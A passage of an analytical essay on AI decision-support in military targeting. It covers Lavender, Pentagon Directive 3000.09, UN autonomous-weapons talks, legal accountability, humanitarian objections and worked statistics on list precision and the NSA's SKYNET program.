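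But "reasonable" gives little guidance to an analyst with a score on his screen. No treaty specifies whether it is reasonable to rely on a program that was right about nine people in ten last month if the army has since lowered its threshold. Military lawyers have also had much longer to think about informants than about membership scores. Somebody still has to turn the general duty into a rule about how much checking is enough, and militaries have mostly left that to internal policy.

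There are also good non-legal reasons to call off a strike. An article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, explains that under British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The article gives the hypothetical example of a senior enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. But he is talking to a faction that is secretly exploring a ceasefire, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks.

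A program could estimate how likely peace talks are to succeed, but a person would still have to decide how much a chance of peace is worth. This seems a strong reason to keep a person in charge of strikes on senior figures. It protects a suspected foot soldier less, because hardly anyone will ask whether his death would upset a negotiation.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the 2023 version, like the original, does not define that phrase.

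The directive does not require a person to approve every strike. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive sets requirements that a weapon has to meet, including reviews. So a weapon that picks its own targets can comply if reviewers think its operators used enough judgment in deciding where and when to switch it on.

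When CNN asked about the rules for using AI in war, the Pentagon official cited this directive and said that a human operator "has always been in the loop". Even if that is accurate, it describes what the military has done so far, and the directive leaves room to do otherwise.

The directive probably does not cover most targeting software, which supports decisions but does not engage targets. Its 2012 text, which FAS quotes, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages targets that an operator has selected.

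CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports this reading. It concludes that treating the software that links sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated and criticizes the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Decision support does have some rules. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in general, which also call for "appropriate levels of judgment". They require deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias and systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences. These principles should apply to a program like Maven, but they don't specify how long an officer should spend on a file or what evidence to look at.

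Congress may not fill the gap either. A 2026 Senate defence bill would write into law a requirement for human judgment and some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like.

### The revised doctrine and the overdue update

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the procedures the American armed forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not publish the new text, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy. The Straits Times carries Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

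The doctrine describes current practice as using "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future of targeting describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", a human-on-the-loop arrangement. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

Whether a person or the software initiates strikes matters most when there are more targets than people have time to examine. Suppose software produces 30 targets in an hour and an officer has time to examine 20. The other ten are struck without anyone having examined them if the software initiates strikes and he only monitors, but not if he has to initiate each strike himself.

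The chapter describes a possible future, so it would be unfair to read it as permission to do this now. Elsewhere in the document, the Pentagon warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and writes that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. The document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

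The Pentagon's public statements are firmer. An official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. This fits the doctrine's account of current practice, but it does not promise that the practice will continue, and it lets the department decide which decisions count as critical.

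One of the doctrine's more practical suggestions is to have AI compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. This could reveal that a building has changed use since an old photograph was taken. It would do less to confirm a person's identity if the platforms were all tracking the same phone.

In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the rules in Directive 3000.09 and told it to review them every year after that. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle.

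The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In late September officials were still revising the directive, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether the update will extend to decision support, define "appropriate", or make it easier to remove the human approval step.

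### A supplier's condition

The official position commits the Pentagon to little, as its dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows. American forces used Anthropic's Claude model in the Iran war to sift data and flag potential targets for commanders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

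That is close to what Hegseth told the Senate. But the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguard against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes as "unprecedented coercive actions", and a legal battle followed.

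Both sides could accept a human decision on today's strikes, but they disagreed about whether a supplier could make it a condition. The Pentagon has a reasonable case, since commanders answer for their strikes under the law and a software company does not, and an army could hardly operate under different rules for every product it buys. But "any lawful use" does not guarantee human approval, because neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 explicitly requires a person to approve each strike. A contract clause was one of the few places where anybody could have written that requirement down.

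### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument. According to the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, the agreed text requires control and human judgment and includes measures on accountability. He made these remarks at a preparatory meeting the following week, and they appear in an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

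An earlier draft was more specific. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on the last day pressing for changes and got several provisions removed, including one that required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Its sources were three people familiar with the closed sessions, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian summary. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not comment further.

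Austria's delegate gave some support to this account when he publicly regretted that "important paragraphs" had disappeared at the last minute, though he did not name the countries responsible. Russia holds that existing law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

The deleted provision described what the Pentagon says it already does. A government can have honest reasons for refusing to write its own practice into an international text. For instance, the wording might also cover an air defence system that has seconds to stop a missile. Still, the deletion weakens the argument that new rules are unnecessary because a person always checks, since a government should have little difficulty agreeing to a practice that is already settled.

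The Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was "still open", while the Red Cross said the conference had missed an opportunity, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

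Even a strong treaty might not cover a decision-support program like Lavender. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, covers an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A natural reading of that wording excludes decision support.

The status of software connected directly to weapons is less clear. In September, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained that the agreed definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not its intended purpose. A network that could find a target and fire by itself would therefore seem to count, even if its operators always waited for approval. An army could avoid the definition by building in an approval step that the software cannot skip, even if an officer spent only 20 seconds on it.

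### Does approval keep someone responsible?

Supporters of the official position say that a human decision makes a person responsible for every strike. This is the position's main moral advantage over full automation, but it disappears if the approval is only nominal. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

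Elliott tests the Israeli claim by comparing the number of targets with the number of lawyers available to review them. In the first 100 hours of its air campaign in October 2023, Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most about 50 military lawyers worked in rotation at the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts and other duties, Elliott guesses that ten were reviewing targets at any one time.

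On those figures, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target if he did nothing else and took no breaks. Elliott finds it implausible that they could have reviewed the targets diligently at that pace. Seventeen minutes is very little time to review a new file on a person, though it may be enough to confirm a rocket site that analysts had already validated. Even then, somebody still had to check who was near the site.

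Cox, an academic who spent seven years as a military lawyer, objected in a reply below Elliott's article that no rule requires a lawyer to review every file. He considered such review good practice when staff are available, as in the later years of the Afghan war, but not always possible in a much larger conflict. He argued that a well-trained commander can decide for himself and bring the doubtful cases to his lawyer. Cox also criticised Elliott for trusting anonymous sources, and thought it just as reasonable to infer that Israel had used technology to comply with the law.

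Cox is right that a shortage of lawyers does not prove that the strikes were unlawful. But he also recalled taking part in thousands of reviews, and said that his concerns had several times averted a mistake that would certainly have killed civilians. If so, a specialist with time to read the file catches errors that commanders and analysts miss. An army that drops this review in a larger war should expect to miss more of them.

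Elliott and Cox also disagreed about whether to separate the people who identify targets from those who attack them. Elliott regards this separation as an important safeguard because it stops the people who carry out attacks from also choosing the victims. Cox replied that intelligence and operations staff work best side by side, and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. The two ideas are compatible if staff work together but a different person still has to approve the identification. Mimran and Dahan describe another Israeli program, Fire Factory, as merging the development of targets with the analysis of how to strike them. Combining both steps in one program makes it easier to skip the separate approval.

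### Proving a crime

Elliott imagines a crude model that flags any man of fighting age connected to Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He writes that killing someone solely because the model flagged him would be "reckless and undeniably criminal". It does seem reckless, but a conviction would be much harder to obtain than "undeniably" implies, because prosecutors have to prove what the accused knew and intended.

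The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, by default requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to it. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal applied a somewhat lower standard for conviction in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians but that mere negligence was not.

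Suppose an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a strike on a man because his superiors have told him that the program's target list is 90% accurate. The strike kills the man, who turns out to be a baker. The officer did not intend to attack a civilian, because he thought the man was a militant. To show recklessness, a prosecutor would have to prove that he knowingly took an unjustified risk. The officer can answer that every strike carries some risk, and that his commanders had tested the program and ordered him to use it. If a court accepts that his reliance on it was reasonable, he is not guilty.

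If each name has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 100 names are all right is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. An officer who approves 100 names can therefore be practically certain that at least one person on his list is not a militant, but he does not know which one. In each separate case, he can truthfully say that he thought the target was probably lawful. Criminal trials usually concern particular attacks, so it is difficult to prosecute him for what he knew about the list as a whole.

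The commander who set the policy is in a weaker legal position than the analyst. If he knew the error rate and still dropped the individual checks, he made a deliberate choice about the whole list, with more time and more authority to do otherwise. Prosecutors might also use command responsibility, which can make a commander liable for subordinates' crimes that he should have known about and failed to prevent. But that requires a crime by a subordinate, and the analysts may each have a defence. The better case would probably rest on the commander's own orders.

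A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and an army can discipline or remove an officer without a criminal trial. So commanders remain legally answerable, but how much this restrains them depends on whether anyone investigates and can find out what they knew.

### Records that could show a real decision

Machine-aided decisions could be easier to investigate than older ones, because software can record everything it displays. An analyst who relied on memory and a telephone call in 2003 may have left very little record of the decision.

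The article in War on the Rocks uses the review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021 as its model. Investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed, which gave the military something to correct. The article warns that this kind of review would fail if a program nominated targets in a way nobody could trace, and argues that such systems must remain auditable.

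A useful record would need to include more than a name and an approval. For example, a log might show that a man's file appeared at 14:02:10 with a score of 83, when the threshold was 80, and that an officer approved it at 14:02:30 without opening any of the intercepts. Those details would settle most arguments about whether the officer examined the file independently. If the threshold had been 90 the day before, the log should also record who lowered it.

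Engineers would have to save the version of the program and the data it used on that day. They could rerun the program without one piece of evidence, such as a recent change of phone, and see whether the man would still have passed the threshold. This shows which evidence made the difference, though it doesn't fully explain how a complicated program reached its score. A log of rejected names matters too, because an officer who has approved 500 names in a row may not have been judging them.

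Such records could also protect careful officers. An analyst who spent two hours on a file, found a second source and recorded his doubts could show that a mistake was reasonable. An analyst who objected could show who overruled him.

The log's weakness is that the army owns it and can keep it secret, delete it or never create it. The Israeli military had already failed to keep records of the Gospel's targets that analysts rejected. Outside investigators would need a legal right to see the records, and neither military has offered them one for these systems.

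The War on the Rocks article goes further and proposes using AI to improve the review itself. A second program could look up precedents or raise legal and strategic objections to each recommendation. Some targeting experts suggest automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, with any anomaly sent to a person. The article acknowledges that software may also narrow the choices a commander sees, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

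A second program would help most if it had different evidence from the first, such as the news reports that could have shown the Takhar analysts that Zabet Amanullah was a real person.

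## The case against automating decisions to attack people

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva, calls on states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states have rules that keep people in real control and make the systems explainable and traceable. No such rules would satisfy critics who object to treating people as data, to the surveillance that supplies the data, or to hunting junior fighters in their homes at all.

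### Resemblance is not membership

Lavender's score reportedly measures how closely a man's data resemble those of known members of armed groups. Human Rights Watch argues that the score is no basis for treating him as a target, because the behaviour that raises it need not be illegal or threatening.

A man who fires rockets for Hamas might have a cousin who delivers bread in the same streets. If they phone the same people, sleep in the same building and changed phones in the same month, a program that scores people on this data would give them both the same score, say 85. The first man is a lawful target because he fires rockets, but the data doesn't record that, so any threshold that selects him also selects his cousin.

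Human Rights Watch compares scoring a whole population with predictive policing, in which police process data on people not suspected of a crime and so, in its view, presume their guilt. Scoring can likewise reverse the presumption that a person is a civilian, because each resident has a score before anyone has looked at him. If his score passes the threshold and staff approve names by default, he stays on the list unless somebody finds a reason to remove him.

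The organisation also objects to the category "terrorist". The tool that Yoav of Unit 8200 described in his lecture was for "finding new terrorists", but neither human rights law nor the law of war defines that term. A program that sorts people into terrorists and others therefore does not apply the legal test, however well it sorts them.

One reply is that human analysts also infer from patterns of behavior that someone belongs to an armed group. If a man phones three commanders and visits a weapons store every Thursday, an analyst concludes that he is probably a member because people who do these things usually are. The analysts behind the Takhar strike reasoned from a map of phone calls without any scoring program. An army could hardly fight a secretive group without this kind of inference.

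But an analyst who suspects a man can look for a fact that is true only of him, such as a recording of him giving orders. Suppose 100 men leave a hall and 90 of them have just joined the armed wing. An attacker who picks one at random will be right nine times in ten, but everything he knows about that man is equally true of the ten civilians. A high score leaves an officer in much the same position until somebody investigates further. Human Rights Watch's objection is therefore convincing against an army that relies on the score alone. The wording of the proposed moratorium seems to allow an army to use scores only to choose which files to open.

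### A judgment about one man

The International Committee of the Red Cross argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that whether the law protects a person from attack depends on his status, conduct and intent, and on what his actions cause. It says nobody can reduce these assessments to formulas or numerical values. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

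Fighters can also gain protection within seconds if they surrender or a wound leaves them defenceless. Suppose Lavender correctly identifies the rocket crewman, and a shell then paralyses him. When his family brings him home from hospital, the phone in his pocket triggers an entry alert. All four checks are correct, but the law protects him if the attacker knows or should know about his condition.

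The position paper covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The Red Cross wants a treaty banning any that target people. Its president and the UN secretary-general renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026, warning that humanity was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

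The ICRC is more accepting of decision-support software, which the position paper leaves out. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC accepts that such software may reduce civilian harm, for instance by alerting troops to civilians nearby. It says the outputs "can inform but must not displace" legal determinations, and that someone who attacks solely on the software's output is a "human rubber stamp". It also wants armies to ask first whether they should use such a tool at all, and never to feed the tool's recommendations, without further human intervention, directly into weapons that attack people.

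Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues that some decision-support designs reduce a person's role to "nominal input", so they can undermine human judgment much as autonomous weapons do. This fits the officers' accounts of 20-second approvals. The article also claims that the motive for using such systems is to legitimise controversial weapons, but the officers describe an army trying to find targets quickly more than one seeking legal cover.

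The Red Cross's argument is stronger for some targets than for others. The thief's intent matters because he is a civilian. Under the broad American test of membership, a group member's status is closer to a question of whether he is on a roster, which a program might answer correctly. The argument is stronger under the Red Cross's narrower test, which depends on his role in the fighting.

This objection also applies to much ordinary bombing. A pilot who bombs a building at night cannot see whether a man inside has been paralysed, even if a person chose the target. But an officer with time to investigate might at least learn that the man had been in hospital.

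### People as data

*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) makes the fullest moral argument, which is that systematic killing degrades both the people it targets and the people who carry it out. Targets are treated as members of a category and have no chance to show that they do not belong in it, while the people who kill them stop exercising their own judgment.

They base the second claim on Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who asked in 1973 how people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. Kelman described three processes:

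- **Authorisation:** people leave the moral question to an authority.
- **Routinisation:** the work becomes a series of small tasks, and people concentrate on doing each one properly.
- **Dehumanisation:** people stop thinking that moral rules protect the victim.

Renic and Schwarz think a computer can take the place of the authority, because people tend to defer to a system they do not understand. *Crimes of Dispassion* is about autonomous weapons, but their *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) applies the argument to the Gospel, which leaves the decision to people. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz says Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" are among the systems that erode moral restraint. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) also draws on Kelman to explain how people may lose moral skills when machines take over the work.

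Critics of automated targeting draw some of their best evidence from the American drone programme, in which people chose the targets. Officials first justified the strikes as a response to confirmed terrorists "at the highest level". Standards fell as the strikes became routine, and the journalist Ryan Devereaux later described the targets as a "never-ending stream of nobodies". An American intelligence source said analysts stopped using a man's name and thought of him as a "selector", a term for an identifier such as a phone number. Barack Obama said he had to remind everyone involved that "this isn't target practice".

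Israeli veterans gave similar accounts to the London Review of Books. David, a reservist who worked in intelligence after 7 October, said some colleagues were shocked by talk of killing hundreds of civilians to reach senior Hamas officials, but they "compartmentalise their moral feelings". Some of them spent the morning at a technology job in Tel Aviv and the afternoon in a command room.

These accounts are good evidence that restraint weakened, but much weaker evidence that lists or software caused it. War, fear and pressure from commanders could have had the same effect. Renic and Schwarz also choose historical cases that went badly, including the Boer War and the American body counts in Vietnam, so those cases cannot show how often systematic methods lead to atrocity.

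Defenders of autonomous weapons think that a lack of emotion can protect people. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that wants to ban some of these weapons, quotes a summary of the roboticist Ron Arkin's view that autonomous weapons would not seek revenge or get angry or scared. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, argues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that combat with machines will "eventually be more ethical and more humane" than combat with human soldiers. He was answering critics who consider him too optimistic about the technology, including Schwarz and Renic in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025).

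Arkin and Heller are right that rage causes many atrocities. Renic and Schwarz agree, but reply that some of the worst killing in history was cold and orderly. A program's lack of anger restrains an army only if it makes angry people stop. In Gaza, rage and orderly killing seem to have gone together. Alon, another Israeli veteran, came to think that the army cared more about revenge than lasting security, and said the army's simplest course was to "let the machines do it".

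Renic and Schwarz also make a claim about human dignity that does not depend on whether restraint weakens. A remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can fire the same missile and cause the same wounds, so Renic and Schwarz locate the wrong in how the target was chosen. An autonomous system cannot weigh a person's moral worth. A human using decision support could, but hardly does so when approving a name in seconds.

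Artillery is a difficult case for this view. Gunners who shell a trench know nothing about the men in it except that they belong to the other side, and few people think this violates the men's dignity in some special way. The best answer seems to be that soldiers in a trench are openly taking part in the war. A man on a secret list may not know that anyone has classified him as a fighter, and he cannot dispute the classification.

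### Watching a whole population

Israel needed data on almost everyone in Gaza in order to score them. Human Rights Watch argues that Israel gathered much of this data before the war in violation of the right to privacy under Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which Israel is a party. Interference with privacy has to be necessary and proportionate in each case, which is hard to show when the surveillance covers people whom nobody suspects. The organisation wants states to keep data gathered in breach of human rights out of any system that contributes to the use of force. The Red Cross similarly recommends "ethically sourced" data.

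Critics can extend this argument beyond privacy by arguing that an army can collect such complete records only where it already has great power over people's lives, so scoring a population is a method used on people under its control. Goodfriend writes in the London Review of Books that Israel has strong data protection laws for its citizens but applies them selectively to Palestinian citizens and gives Palestinians under military rule almost no privacy protection.

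David's experience shows how surveillance can turn into targeting. He had volunteered for a unit that only monitored people, but it became a targeting unit as soon as the war began. The army now saw many of the people the unit had been watching as viable targets, although they had no part in Hamas's military operations. David said the commander wanted to show some success so that military leaders would support the unit's work. Forty-three veterans of Unit 8200 had already refused in 2014 to continue serving against Palestinians, saying that their work exposed innocent people to surveillance, extortion and death.

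This kind of surveillance may also be least useful against the people it is supposed to find. David said that people connected to Hamas's armed wing had thrown away their phones and gone underground. If so, civilians would have made up a larger share of the people who were still easiest to track.

A defender can reply that armies have always spied on their enemies. Human Rights Watch accepts that once fighting begins, the laws of war affect which intrusions count as arbitrary. The claim that the method works only on populations an army controls is also slightly overstated, since an army can buy or steal data on people elsewhere, though covering almost everyone that way would be much harder.

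Banning the data altogether could also lead to deaths. Phone records might show that a suspect spends every night driving an ambulance, and an analyst who ignored them could approve killing him. The surveillance argument is a stronger objection to using such data to add people to a target list than to using it to remove them.

### The objection to the list itself

A more radical critic would say the army should not hunt junior fighters in their homes, even if it identifies them correctly. Renic and Schwarz come closest to this. They write that keeping humans in the process matters less than "humanity", which includes the "rejection of overly expansive categories of targetable enemies". In their view, the point of these systems is "target expansion, not refinement".

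Even if Israeli army analysts had checked all 37,000 names by hand and every name had been right, the army would still have set out to kill tens of thousands of mostly low-ranking men, many of them asleep beside their families. The radical critic objects to the killing itself, however carefully the names are checked.

This conflicts with the view that better human review would solve the problem. Elliott writes that tools like Lavender are not necessarily immoral, and that the list could have been a useful starting point if enough analysts had examined each of the 37,000 people. Human Rights Watch would lift its moratorium once adequate safeguards were in place. Both could accept a slower, more careful version. A radical critic could join them in condemning the 20-second approval, but might see the more careful version as dangerous because it would make the same campaign look respectable.

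The radical objection would apply just as much to a list of 37,000 names on index cards. Software matters because the army could hardly have produced such a list within weeks without it.

The Israeli military rejects "outright" the claim that it had a "policy to kill tens of thousands of people". Its defenders also have a good legal argument, because the law of war permits attacks on members of an armed force whatever their rank. A private asleep in his barracks, for example, is a lawful target because he may fight tomorrow. Human Rights Watch accepts that the law does not forbid attacks on valid targets, such as commanders, when they are at home.

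Bombing a barracks mostly kills soldiers, but bombing a home is likely to kill children. A foot soldier's low rank does not protect him from attack, but it reduces the number of civilian deaths that an attacker can justify. B. said that even a limit of five civilian deaths made attacks very difficult. Applying the proportionality rule strictly would probably prohibit many of the strikes that the radical critic condemns, even without a ban on long target lists. The main disagreement would then be about attacking fighters who live alone.

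### If the program never made a mistake

If a program flagged every member of the armed wing, as the law defines membership, and nobody else, the argument from resemblance would be much weaker, because the man who delivers bread would no longer get the same score as his cousin. But the army would still have to know that the program was perfect. Human Rights Watch points out that tests give only a partial picture of how AI systems behave, and that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another.

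Part of the Red Cross's argument would still hold. The program would still correctly flag the paralysed crewman as a member. Engineers might add software to detect his injury, but they could not settle in the same way how many civilian deaths would be excessive, because people don't agree on the answers a program would need to learn from. The Red Cross also holds that people must make these legal decisions themselves and remain accountable for them.

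Accuracy does not answer the surveillance argument and may strengthen it, because an army with a perfect program would have more reason to watch everyone. The claim about dignity and the objection to the list would also remain, since neither depends on the army picking the wrong man. The worry about restraint would matter less for identifying targets, but officers would still have to decide whether to bomb a man while his children were in the house.

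## How often are the wrong people identified?

The only published accuracy figure for Lavender seems to be 90%. +972 Magazine reported that the figure came from a sample of several hundred names that the Israeli army checked by hand.

### The 90% sample

Staff sampled only people the program had already flagged, so the 90% is its precision, the share of flagged people who are members. Precision differs from accuracy, the share of all residents the program classifies correctly. Accuracy would be of little use to an army, because if 6% of men belong to an armed group, a program that flags nobody is right about 94% of them. The sample also can't be used to estimate how many members the program missed.

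If the sample had 300 names, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

The margin of error is 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true accuracy is probably between about 87% and 93%. On a list of 10,000 names produced in the same way, between 660 and 1,340 would be wrong. This is a reasonably good measurement if the hand checks were sound, and a larger sample would narrow the range.

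A larger sample would not correct a bad definition of membership. +972 Magazine reports in one passage that the program was 90% accurate in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10% were not members of Hamas's military wing. A policeman in Gaza may be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. Nobody has published how many of the people confirmed as affiliated were in the military wing. If staff had confirmed 270 of 300 people as affiliated, but 45 of the 270 were police or civil defence workers outside the military wing, the program would have been 90% accurate on affiliation and only 75% accurate on membership of the military wing.

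The checkers could also have repeated the program's mistakes if they relied on the same phone records that had misled it. If 240 of the 300 were members, for example, the checkers might have wrongly confirmed half of the other 60. They would then have reported 270 correct names, or 90%, when the true figure was 80%.

The sample may have made Lavender look less accurate than it was. An analyst might find nothing on file about a junior operative whom the army had never tracked, and count him as a mistake. Nobody outside the army can tell which kind of error was more common without the records of the check. The testimony about a loose definition of "Hamas operative" makes it somewhat more likely that the accuracy figure is too high.

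The 10% error rate found in the sample may not apply to all 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak. The total depended on the threshold the army set for marking someone, and the sample tested only the threshold in use at the time. If the list reached 37,000 because the army had lowered the threshold, it probably included more non-members than the 3,700 that a 10% error rate implies.

### What a lower threshold does

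A hypothetical example shows the effect of the threshold. In a territory of 500,000 men, 30,000 belong to an armed group, a base rate of 6%. At a strict threshold, a program flags 80% of the members and 0.5% of the other men, while at a looser threshold it flags 90% of the members and 2% of the other men.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 24,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 |
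| Others flagged | 2,350 | 9,400 | 7,050 |
| Total flagged | 26,350 | 36,400 | 10,050 |
| Precision | 91% | 74% | 30% |

There are nearly 16 times as many non-members as members, so both error rates represent many people even though the percentages are small. Loosening the threshold raises the share of non-members flagged by 1.5 percentage points, which adds 7,050 people to the list.

The last column matters most for days when the army ran short of targets and lowered the threshold. If it had already attacked or ruled out everyone above the strict threshold, everyone it attacked on such a day came from the added group, 70% of whom are not members in the example. An officer who remembered that the sample was 90% accurate would expect one mistake in ten instead of seven.

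The real drop in accuracy may have been much smaller, since the army may have lowered the threshold only slightly, and no one has published Lavender's error rates at different thresholds. Some drop is hard to avoid, though, because if a program ranks people at all well, those just below the old threshold are less likely to be members than those above it. The army needed to check a new sample of the added names each time it lowered the threshold. The officers mention internal checks that put the program's accuracy at 90%, but they do not describe a separate check at the lower thresholds.

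Precision can also fall when the program and its threshold don't change. Suppose that after some months only 10,000 members are left in the data, because the others have died or thrown away their phones. The program still flags 80% of members, now 8,000 people, and it still flags 2,350 non-members. Its precision has dropped from 91% to 77%.

### From a correct name to a correct strike

Mistakes about phones and presence come on top of mistakes in the list. If membership, phone and presence are each right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the share of attacks that reach a member is:

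0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or about 73%

Suppose that 90% of the people targeted are members, 90% of those members have the phone linked to them, and 90% of those with the right phone are at home when the bomb falls. Out of 100 attacks, ten would be aimed at non-members, nine at members whose phone is with someone else, and about eight at members who are out. Only the 90% for membership has any basis in testimony, and the other two figures are invented. If hours of delay before the bombing reduced the chance that the man was still at home to 70%, fewer than 57 attacks in 100 would reach a member.

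If each of the three checks is right 90% of the time, between 70% and 90% of attacks reach a member. The share is 70% if the errors never happen in the same attack, because 30 attacks in 100 then fail, and 90% if they always happen together, because only ten fail. The errors are unlikely to be independent, but the share stays within this range however they are related.

Lavender's errors probably overlapped, since B., the senior officer who used it, blamed most of them on phones that had changed hands. If staff had already counted some of those cases among the 10% in the sample, multiplying by a separate error rate for phones counts them twice, and the 73% estimate is too low.

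The checks can also become more or less accurate together over time. Suppose each check is right 95% of the time in quiet weeks and 85% of the time in weeks when families are fleeing. If the number of attacks is the same in both kinds of week, each check is right 90% of the time on average, and about 74% of attacks reach a member. But that share is 86% in the quiet weeks and only 61% in the others, so a commander who knows only the average will be far too confident when families are fleeing.

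An army can avoid assuming that the errors are independent by measuring how often the name is right, how often the phone is right when the name is right, and how often the man is at home when both are right. Multiplying these figures gives the share of cases in which all three are right, even if the errors are related. The officers' accounts contain only the first figure.

### SKYNET's error figures

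The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces secret slides from June 2012 in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) evaluated its own scoring program, which was meant to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan from mobile phone records. The analysts knew of seven phones that couriers used and wanted to find phones with similar behaviour among about 55 million others, without tracing calls from the known couriers. The program compared 80 features, including travel patterns.

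The analysts tested it as follows:

1. They chose 100,000 Pakistani phones at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.
2. They trained the program on six of the seven couriers and scored the one they had left out.
3. They repeated this until they had left out each courier once.
4. They set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, and counted how many of the random phones still scored above it.

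The program first compared each phone with the average profile of the known couriers. The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a phone's behaviour. Finally, they added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the phone numbers with "interesting" travel patterns.

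| Method | Random phones wrongly flagged | The same rate applied to 55 million phones | Phones in the top 500 already under surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average courier profile | 20% | 11 million | Not given |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 5 |
| Random forest with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 21 |

A rate of 0.008% amounts to about eight wrongly flagged phones out of 100,000. With a count that small, chance alone could put the true total among 55 million phones anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 8,700.

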